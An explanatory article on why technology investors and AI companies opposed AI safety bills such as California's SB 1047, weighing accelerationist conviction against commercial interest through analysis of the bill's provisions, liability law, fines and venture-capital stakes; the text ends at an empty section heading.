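# Why Investors and AI Executives Opposed AI Safety Bills: Accelerationist Conviction or Commercial Interest

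## The bills and the people who opposed them

Between 2024 and 2026, technology investors and most of the leading American AI companies opposed a series of AI safety bills. These bills put duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. AI regulation in general also covers privacy, biased hiring software and faked images. The conflict began in California over Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. It then spread to New York, Congress and the November 2026 midterm elections. Observers still disagree about the opponents' motives.

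### Frontier models and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's output. Training takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so few companies can afford it. The developer or someone else can later fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on a smaller body of data to change how it behaves.

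Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, fix faults and withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. This gives startups and university researchers a powerful model without paying to train it. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can fine-tune them to remove the safeguards. Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about what responsibility developers should have for copies they no longer control.

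Calls for legal duties grew out of warnings from within the field. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading companies also promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, but these promises were voluntary, and Congress had passed no law to back them. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, presented SB 1047 as a way to write those commitments into law. There is also an economic argument for doing so, because a company that skips a safety test saves time and money, while most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would have no connection to the company.

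### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models." Until 2027, a model counted as covered only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^26. No publicly known model had passed that threshold when Wiener introduced the bill. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. Since a model had to meet both conditions, cheaper computing would have exempted some large models and would not have brought small firms under the bill.

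A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, and took on a developer's duties, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Everything else in the bill depended on the idea of a critical harm, which a covered model had to cause or "materially enable". The term took in:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone makes or uses;
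- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Legislators excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. They also excluded harms caused by other software that contained a model as one component, if the model did not materially add to the software's ability to cause the harm.

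The developer had duties at each stage of a model's life. Before training began, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. The requirement did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, a limit that heated descriptions of a "kill switch" often omitted. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, how it would account for later modifications of the model, and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish this protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and name senior staff responsible for following it.

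Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. The developer made this judgment itself, without an official's advance approval, and was accountable for it afterward.

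The bill would also have required oversight after a model's release. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from preventing employees from taking concerns about critical harm to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punishing them for doing so, and required them to offer an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

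The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders to stop a violation. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to customers, and a court could hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had structured themselves unreasonably to avoid liability. The fines were modest for a company with billions in revenue, so the damages and the power to stop a release were probably the larger financial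 risk.

### From introduction to veto

The bill was stricter when Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, than it later became. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. This test was demanding because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.

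The most important changes came on August 15, when the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments from Wiener. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill. Developers now had to show "reasonable care" against critical harm, rather than the "reasonable assurance" that earlier drafts had demanded. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, based on what a sensible person would have done in the same position. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges over false compliance certificates, limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk, and made the $10 million floor for fine-tuning permanent.

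The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new office that would have supervised developers. Its main tasks, including updating the computing threshold and writing rules for auditors, went to the existing Government Operations Agency. The bill kept a new Board of Frontier Models to oversee that work, so the change is only partly described by the common summary "no new regulator". The amendments expanded the board from five members to nine, with seats for the AI industry and the open-source community.

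The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. (Wiener's office announced slightly different totals on the day of each vote.) Opposition in the Senate had risen from one vote to nine even as the bill became milder. This fits the "intense lobbying campaign" that Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, attributed to the tech industry, although a roll call alone cannot establish why anyone voted as they did. The bill was worth fighting over because, as Brice also pointed out, it would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law. It applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered.

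Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings (Newsom, 2024).

### The main actors

Only a few companies were likely to train a covered model soon. Several of the loudest opponents were not among them, and their only stake in the bill came from the startups they funded or their views on technology policy.

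- Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.
- Andreessen Horowitz, usually shortened to a16z, is a venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It invests in AI startups, and campaigned publicly against SB 1047.
- Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, gives very young companies money and advice in return for a share of their ownership. It organized startup founders against the bill.
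- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came out against the bill in August 2024 and argued that rules of this kind should come from the federal government.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, opposed it too. At the time it was the most prominent American developer of open-weight frontier models, under the name Llama.
- Google, which develops the Gemini models and also rents out computing power, was another opponent.
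- Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, took a middle course. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it could not support the bill without amendments, as the public broadcaster KQED reported. After the August changes it wrote to Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the costs.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill.

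Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position. The bill also divided people who had no frontier model to sell. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and several Democratic members of Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

### After the veto

Starting in 2025, the industry opposed state AI laws in general rather than just one bill. Its main goal became preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. It also began to spend heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

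- May 22, 2025: The US House of Representatives passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate strikes out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by OpenAI's president and by investors in the company, launches; a rival network with money from Anthropic's chief executive, Public First, follows some months later, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, recounts.
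- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a milder law centered on transparency; the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had noted that, unlike SB 1047, it did not oblige developers to be able to shut a model down.
- December 11, 2025: President Donald Trump signs an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a comparable state law, after negotiating a softer version with legislators.
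- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- June 2026: Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act and a target of Leading the Future, loses a Democratic primary for Congress in New York.
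- September 2026: Senate negotiators circulate a draft that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections, in which the super PACs favoring faster AI development had little to show for their money, as Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported.
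- November 2026: Wiener wins Pelosi's seat in Congress, defeating the candidate she had endorsed, in the race covered by CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

There are three rival explanations for the opposition, and they disagree about which motive mattered most, since one person can have several. One is that the opponents acted on conviction, holding beliefs about technology, markets or humanity's future that would have led them to fight these bills even with no money at stake. Another is that they acted from commercial interest, to protect their investments or market position or to limit their costs or legal liability. The third is that they objected on the merits, judging these particular bills badly designed, and might have accepted better ones.

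## The case that conviction drove the opposition

Before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, several of the investors who later fought it had explained why they wanted AI to develop quickly. They wrote that slowing AI down is a serious moral wrong. Anyone who believed that had a reason to oppose the bill, even with no money invested in AI.

### The main texts

In June 2023 a16z published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words by its co-founder Marc Andreessen. He already had regulation in mind. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

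Andreessen credits human intelligence with improving individual lives and producing most of humanity's material progress. He believes AI would add to that intelligence, so he considers developing and spreading it a "moral obligation". He rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society through harmful content, end employment or cause crippling inequality. He accepts only the fear that it will help bad people do bad things. He considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest danger and concludes that the West should build AI as fast as it can. His plan, which The Decoder summarized in *Will AI save the world?*, would leave companies of every size free to build AI and put no barriers on open-source AI. It would also stop big companies from achieving regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain.

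Four months later, Andreessen (2023) stated the same outlook more broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He named three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries' populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concluded that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He also held that "everything good is downstream of growth." In his account of markets, competition lowers prices, people spend what they save on new things, and their demand leads to further inventions. He called this loop the "techno-capital machine", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Land. To keep it going, he endorsed accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. On this view, a rule that slows technology harms everyone the technology would have made healthier or richer, as well as the companies that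 have to obey the rule.

Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, turned the outlook into a policy on political donations. On December 14, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would support candidates for the first time and would judge them only by their attitude to technology. He thought the law should govern how AI behaves without regulating "math, FLOPs" or research methods. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetical steps whose number would help determine which models SB 1047 covered. Horowitz had therefore rejected rules based on computation about eight weeks before Wiener introduced the bill. He supported some regulation, praising the internet rules of the 1990s for protecting consumers while the industry thrived, and gave nuclear power as an example of bad regulation.

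Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who posted under the name Beff Jezos, founded the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from a hypothesis in physics that when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of it. The paper presents life, then intelligence, then capitalism as products of this tendency, and says capitalism directs resources toward whatever helps civilization grow. Jezos and bayeslord wanted people to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

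Verdon's ideas attracted investors including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* notes that Andreessen put e/acc in his Twitter biography. Both men's organizations later campaigned against SB 1047. But a label in a biography is weak evidence of belief, and Verdon admitted that the movement's first announcement was partly a joke.

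### Three separate beliefs

This outlook combines three beliefs that a person could hold separately, though people on both sides often treat it as a single creed. The beliefs are that AI poses little catastrophic risk, that delaying AI causes more deaths than it prevents, and that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

Andreessen believes that AI will not turn on people of its own accord. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he called that fear a "profound category error." He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But he also wrote that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, "no question." Concern about such misuse motivated much of SB 1047, which had provisions on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.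 Andreessen therefore saw a serious danger in misuse, but he thought the remedy was to enforce existing criminal law and to use AI for defense. The manifesto adds no new argument about risk, and only lists "existential risk" among the names of what he considers a campaign to demoralize society. Horowitz did not discuss catastrophic risk in his statement.

The belief about delay is clearest in the manifesto. Andreessen expected AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so he believed that slowing it would let people die, and he called allowing those preventable deaths "a form of murder." 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, went slightly further than he had. He condemned "deceleration", which would not include a rule that made AI safer without slowing it. Horowitz made a similar claim about biology,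 where he feared that safety rules harm far more people than they save, but he did not explicitly extend it to AI. Jezos and bayeslord objected to delay because it would leave the universe with less intelligence, not because of the number of lives lost.

Only the e/acc notes welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and argued that intelligence would have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars. They expected future generations to look back on attachment to the human form much as people now look back on the belief that the sun circles the Earth. This view is, or is very close to, successionism, which holds that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* reports that Verdon has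 also said he is indifferent to human extinction.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called such descriptions a smear. The commenter said Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This answers only part of the charge, since someone who values consciousness of any kind can want the universe to contain conscious beings without minding whether they are human.

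Andreessen took the opposite view from successionists, who hope to see the human species replaced. He wrote that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that people would always be "masters of technology". He also wanted the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, which is hard to reconcile with wanting humans replaced. He did name Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among his "patron saints", but the list also includes Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt, so it is better read as a list of people he admires than as a statement of doctrine. Critics who call Andreessen a successionist because he used the e/acc label contradict what he wrote.

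### The 2 percent argument

If Andreessen is right about who benefits from innovation, defending his investments may also have meant defending humanity. In the manifesto he cited the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that innovators capture about 2 percent of the economic value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices and better products. Other people gain $49 for every dollar the innovator keeps, which Andreessen rounded to 50 to 1 and called "inherently philanthropic." By the same arithmetic, a law that prevented an AI company from earning a dollar through innovation would cost the public far more than it cost the company. An investor who believed this could lobby for his own portfolio and sincerely think of it as public service.

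The figure comes from serious research. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives Nordhaus's estimate as 2.2 percent for American business outside farming since the Second World War. He calculated that innovators capture about 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20 percent a year as competitors imitate them and patents expire. If an invention created $100 of value every year, its maker would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and so on, for a total of about $35 of the $2,000 created over twenty years.

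Andreessen's use of the figure is harder to defend. Nordhaus was measuring profits above the normal return on investment and risk-taking, so an investor's total earnings can be well over 2 percent of the gains. The number is also an average across very different industries, and venture capitalists make money by finding exceptions to it. Drug companies with strong patents may capture a large share of the gains, while the benefits of better weather forecasting go almost entirely to the public. Nordhaus used the estimate to suggest that investors in the dot-com boom had overestimated the share of value that technology firms would keep.

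A more basic problem with applying the 2 percent figure to AI safety bills is that it describes how people divide the benefits of an innovation and does not measure harm to outsiders. If a company keeps only a little of the good its model does and pays for only a little of the damage, it has too little market incentive to innovate or to be careful. Supporters of SB 1047 were worried about the weak incentive to be careful. The figure may be a good argument for subsidizing research, but it does not show that what is profitable for an AI company is also safe for everyone else.

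### From belief to opposition

None of these authors wrote out, step by step, why their beliefs should lead someone to oppose a bill like SB 1047. But their texts contain the parts of an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Technology and markets are the main source of human welfare, and AI is the most valuable technology so far.
2. AI's catastrophic risks are small, or existing law and defensive uses of AI can deal with them.
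3. Slowing AI therefore costs more lives than it saves.
4. Governments know too little about a new technology to restrain it without slowing it.
5. SB 1047 would therefore do more harm than good.

A good deal of history supports the claim that technology improves welfare; vaccines and electric light are clear examples. Axios objected in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that Andreessen ignored or belittled evidence of technology's social and economic harms. It also pointed out that he promised every child an AI tutor without explaining why that should come before food and clean water for the millions of children who lack them. Andreessen had, however, conceded in the June essay that many new technologies led to bad outcomes. The larger problem is that technology's good record overall does not show that any particular technology is safe. Andreessen believes that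 AI's benefits are exceptional but offers little reason why its dangers could not be exceptional too.

Andreessen's case against catastrophic risk depends heavily on whether an AI system can want anything. SB 1047 addressed what a model did, regardless of whether it wanted anything. Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near. This was a fair criticism of some warnings, but it counts in favor of a bill that required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

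He was right that using AI to build a biological weapon is already a crime. But criminal law works mostly by threatening punishment, which will not deter an attacker who expects to die, and punishing an attacker afterward does not help the people already killed. His other remedy, using AI for defense, is more promising, but it works only if defenders act in time, and some attacks may be much easier to launch than to stop.

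The claim about delay depends on numbers that nobody has. If, for illustration, advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a law that delayed it by one month would lead to about 83,000 deaths. If the same law lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 100,000 lives on average and would be worth having. A small enough reduction in risk or a long enough delay would reverse that conclusion. The belief that delay kills is therefore a reason to oppose a law only when combined with a judgment that the risk is low or that the law would do little to reduce it. A serious accident could also provoke a much harsher reaction that slowed AI more than an early safety law would have.

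Andreessen also feared that if American labs slowed down and Chinese labs did not, an authoritarian government might set the terms for everyone. SB 1047 could not have regulated a Chinese lab that stayed out of California. How much this matters again depends on how much the bill would have slowed American labs, which Andreessen could not have estimated in 2023 because the bill did not yet exist.

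The doubts about government have two sources. In his manifesto, Andreessen drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge about an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect enough of it to make good decisions. Jezos and bayeslord reached a similar conclusion from biology. They cited the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness, and argued that regulation slows the progress of civilization by reducing variety. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing, and a technology can spread widely while making people worse off. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* made a related objection, that the universe's tendency to do something does not make it good. The commenter added that supporters tend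 to answer that resisting the universe is pointless, but if that were true, a California bill could not have stopped the progress they wanted, and they would have had little need to oppose it.

Hayek's argument is stronger, but SB 1047 was a poor example of central planning, since it let each developer write its own safety protocol. The market discipline that Andreessen prefers is also incomplete, because it relies on dissatisfied customers going elsewhere, and victims who were never customers cannot do that.

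He had better grounds for worrying that a law might expand over time. In the June essay he argued, from his experience with social media, that once a framework for restricting speech exists, officials and activists keep demanding more restrictions. SB 1047 concerned weapons and infrastructure rather than speech, but it let a state agency change the computing threshold. Someone who expected regulators to expand their powers could reasonably have opposed even a modest bill.

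### How far the texts reveal a motive

The dates are the simplest evidence for conviction. Verdon published his notes about a year and a half before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and Andreessen and Horowitz had both set out their positions by the end of 2023, so they cannot have invented these views to defeat that bill. But they wrote after Washington had begun to discuss regulating AI, and while a16z was already investing in AI. Andreessen ended the June essay by promising that his firm would back as many AI builders as it could. The dates therefore don't rule out the possibility that their philosophy developed alongside the investments.

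The range of subjects also suggests conviction. Andreessen applied the same principles to nuclear power as to AI, and blamed excessive caution for the failure to build more reactors. Horowitz applied them to cryptocurrency and biotechnology. A general belief in technology would explain this consistency, but so might the interests of a diversified venture fund. The legal notice beneath Horowitz's statement acknowledges that a16z acts in its own financial interest when it invests in cryptocurrency. Passages with no obvious commercial use, such as Andreessen's hopes for a much larger human population or his long quotation from Nietzsche, are better evidence. A lobbyist who only wanted to protect AI startups would probably have left these out, and would surely have avoided the word "murder." The firm also did not drop the manifesto after it caused offense. On January 1, 2026, a16z reissued a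 podcast about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

Other statements by the same men fit a commercial motive better. While SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that their firm's political efforts were "entirely focused on defending Little Tech," their name for startups, which a16z invests in. They also connected the success of startups to American technological leadership, so the statement is compatible with a wider belief, but it describes a constituency with money at stake. *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, from Tech Policy Press, argues more bluntly that the project amounts to keeping venture capital gains nearly untaxed and venture portfolios nearly unregulated. Andreessen had himself questioned the financial motives of some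 AI safety advocates, dismissing them as "bootleggers" who were paid to spread fear.

Many e/acc supporters were just people posting online, so their views might be better evidence of conviction. But Verdon himself ran Extropic, an AI hardware startup that had raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. SB 1047 placed no duties on a company for designing chips, so his financial stake in the bill was indirect at most. His published views were also far too strange to have been good marketing.

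The movement's attempt at organized lobbying was small. Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit, launched in early 2024 with Verdon on its board and Brian Chau as its director. In *The Alliance for the Future Manifesto*, the group blamed stagnation for the country's greatest problems and promised to promote the benefits of AI to journalists and lawmakers. It soon began a campaign against SB 1047. Transformer reported that the group made several false claims in the campaign, including that the bill could put developers in jail for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. The closest provision in early drafts exposed developers to perjury charges for false compliance certificates.

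The group's budget does not appear to be public. By March 2026, Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page listed Chau as a former executive director and named no successor, although the group had not announced that it was closing. Any contribution e/acc made to the defeat of SB 1047 probably came more through its influence on wealthy investors and founders than through its own lobbying.

This kind of conviction explains Andreessen's opposition much better than OpenAI's or Google's. Andreessen had argued for years that society should build more and regulate less. The heads of OpenAI's and Google's AI labs had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, and a week later Andreessen published his essay arguing that such fears were superstition.

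## The case that money drove the opposition: liability and venture portfolios

Unlike accelerationist belief, commercial interest can explain why OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs had warned of extinction, ended up on the same side as Andreessen. Both companies were likely to train covered models soon, as was Meta, and a16z owned shares in startups that built AI models or relied on other companies' models. SB 1047 threatened to cost all of them money. On this explanation, the opponents may well have believed what they said about progress, but they fought the bill to protect their businesses.

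How convincing this is depends on how much the bill would have cost each of them, beyond the liability that AI developers already had.

### What negligence law already allowed

The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that the state's Civil Code already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. This is the law of negligence, the most general part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

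*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) said that developers owe that duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people who never signed a contract with them. If a company tests whether its model can write a computer worm and lets the worm escape onto millions of machines, for example, the machines' owners could plausibly sue the company without any new AI law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* pointed out that software has no special exemption.

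Such a suit would still be hard to win. A victim of bank fraud may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. The developer can also argue that it could not have foreseen a criminal's misuse of the model, and courts in different states may disagree about whether such misuse is foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm. He considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, since most courts have not decided whether software counts as a product.

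Character.AI, a chatbot company in a16z's portfolio, soon faced a suit of this kind from a Florida mother whose teenage son had killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it along with four similar cases. SB 1047 would have made no difference, because Character.AI's models were too small for the bill to cover.

### What SB 1047 would have added

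| | Negligence law | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Anyone the developer injured | The state attorney general |
| When | After an injury | After an injury, or earlier to stop a violation |
| What the plaintiff had to show | Carelessness that caused the injury | A violation of the bill's duties |
| What a court could order | Compensation, and punitive damages in the worst cases | Civil penalties, damages, punitive damages and orders to stop the violation |

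The largest change would have let the attorney general go to court before anyone was hurt. Fines required actual harm or an imminent risk, but a court could have ordered a developer to stop any violation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that fines would apply only if a violation led to critical harm, but the final text also allowed them when a developer's breach of one of its duties injured a single person.

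Victims could not have sued under SB 1047, and employees could have done so only to stop retaliation against whistleblowers. But the bill left other laws in place, and it would have made ordinary negligence suits easier to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues explained that courts often treat the violation of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The bill would also have forced developers to produce evidence. A company whose own test records showed that a model could help with a cyberattack would have struggled to argue later that nobody could have foreseen one. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their models' dangers at all, but SB 1047 would have required them to investigate.

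The bill would also have let a court compare a developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If one lab adopted better precautions, its rivals would have had more trouble defending weaker ones.

In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill created new civil liability because contracts between software companies and their users limit most claims under existing law. Such contracts do limit claims by customers who lose money, but they don't apply to a hospital patient who dies during a cyberattack and never agreed to a developer's terms of service. The duty of care therefore already existed, but the firm was right that the bill would have increased developers' legal exposure.

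The bill would have put very little of a16z's own capital at risk. Its clause on affiliated companies applied only to those that had structured themselves to avoid liability, so it was unlikely to cover an ordinary venture fund with a minority stake.

### How large the fines were

The final text capped fines at 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximums would be $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs, and $100 million and $300 million for one with $1 billion. The California Legislature based the calculation on average cloud prices at the time of training, which left out salaries, data and buildings.

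Some opponents described a larger penalty than the bill's. On August 6, the National Venture Capital Association quoted an older draft, which based the penalty on all the costs of developing the model except labor (NVCA, 2024). The a16z letter of August 2 gave the correct basis.

In that letter, a16z reported more than $35 billion in committed capital (money investors have promised to its funds) and holdings in nearly 100 AI companies. The $10 million fine equals about 0.03 percent of that capital, and even the $300 million fine is less than 1 percent. These percentages overstate a16z's exposure, because the developer would have paid the fine. If a16z had owned a tenth of a company that paid $100 million, its stake would have lost about $10 million in value.

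The firm is much larger now. In January 2026 it raised a little more than $15 billion, which brought it to over $90 billion under management (TechCrunch, *The venture firm that ate Silicon Valley just raised another $15 billion*). That total includes gains on past investments, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier $35 billion. For comparison, all American venture firms together raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025 (Axios, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds*, 2026). In August 2026 a16z added $1.75 billion to its fund for more mature startups (*Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion*, 2026) and raised another $1.1 billion for AI hardware (Deutscher, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*, 2026). A state law that slowed AI would cost the firm more today than in 2024.

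### Where more money was at stake

Damages after a disaster could have been far larger than any fine. The bill counted a cyberattack as a critical harm if it caused at least $500 million in damage, which is 50 times the maximum first fine on a $100 million model. But developers already faced much of this risk under negligence law, so the bill only added to their chance of having to pay. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the bill raises the developer's chance of being held liable from 30 to 60 percent, the developer's expected cost rises by $30 million.

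That figure depends heavily on how likely a disaster is. An executive who thought AI catastrophes were practically impossible should have expected to pay almost nothing in damages, though he or she would still have faced lawyers' fees and the risk of a mistaken verdict. Fear of ruinous liability makes more sense for someone who thinks the danger is real.

Delay could have cost more than the fines. SB 1047 set no waiting period, but developers would have had to finish tests and safeguards before release, and a court could have blocked a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a company expected a $1 billion model to earn $1.2 billion in its first year, a one-month delay would postpone $100 million of revenue, as much as the maximum first fine. The company might never recover some of that revenue if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

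For a16z, the supply of open-weight models was probably a more direct concern, because a fund can back many startups that build on them for the price of one frontier lab. The final bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care over copies that others had modified cheaply. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described the fear that companies such as Meta might therefore stop publishing their weights to reduce their liability. Startups would then have had to pay for a closed model or use a weaker one, so a fund could have lost money even if the bill covered none of its companies.

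Venture firms also care about exits, the sales and stock-market listings that turn their shares into cash. In 2026 SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*, published by The Information, put the value of the two deals to a16z at more than $8 billion. If a law had led the buyers to pay 2 percent less, it would have cost the firm $160 million. Exits also help a firm raise its next fund, because investors who haven't gotten their money back have less to commit. Axios blamed a shortage of exits for the weak fundraising of 2025.

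Venture firms earn fees on new funds whether or not the investments succeed. In April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, a16z closed five funds worth $7.2 billion, according to Cooley's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026). Firms commonly charge about 2 percent a year, which would be $144 million on that sum. Anything that made investors less excited about AI in California also threatened this income.

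Finally, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told its clients that SB 1047 could become a model for other states even if it failed. Companies that expected this had a reason to spend more on defeating the bill than it would have cost them in California. New York later imitated the bill with its RAISE Act, as those companies had expected.

### Why venture investors gain from risk

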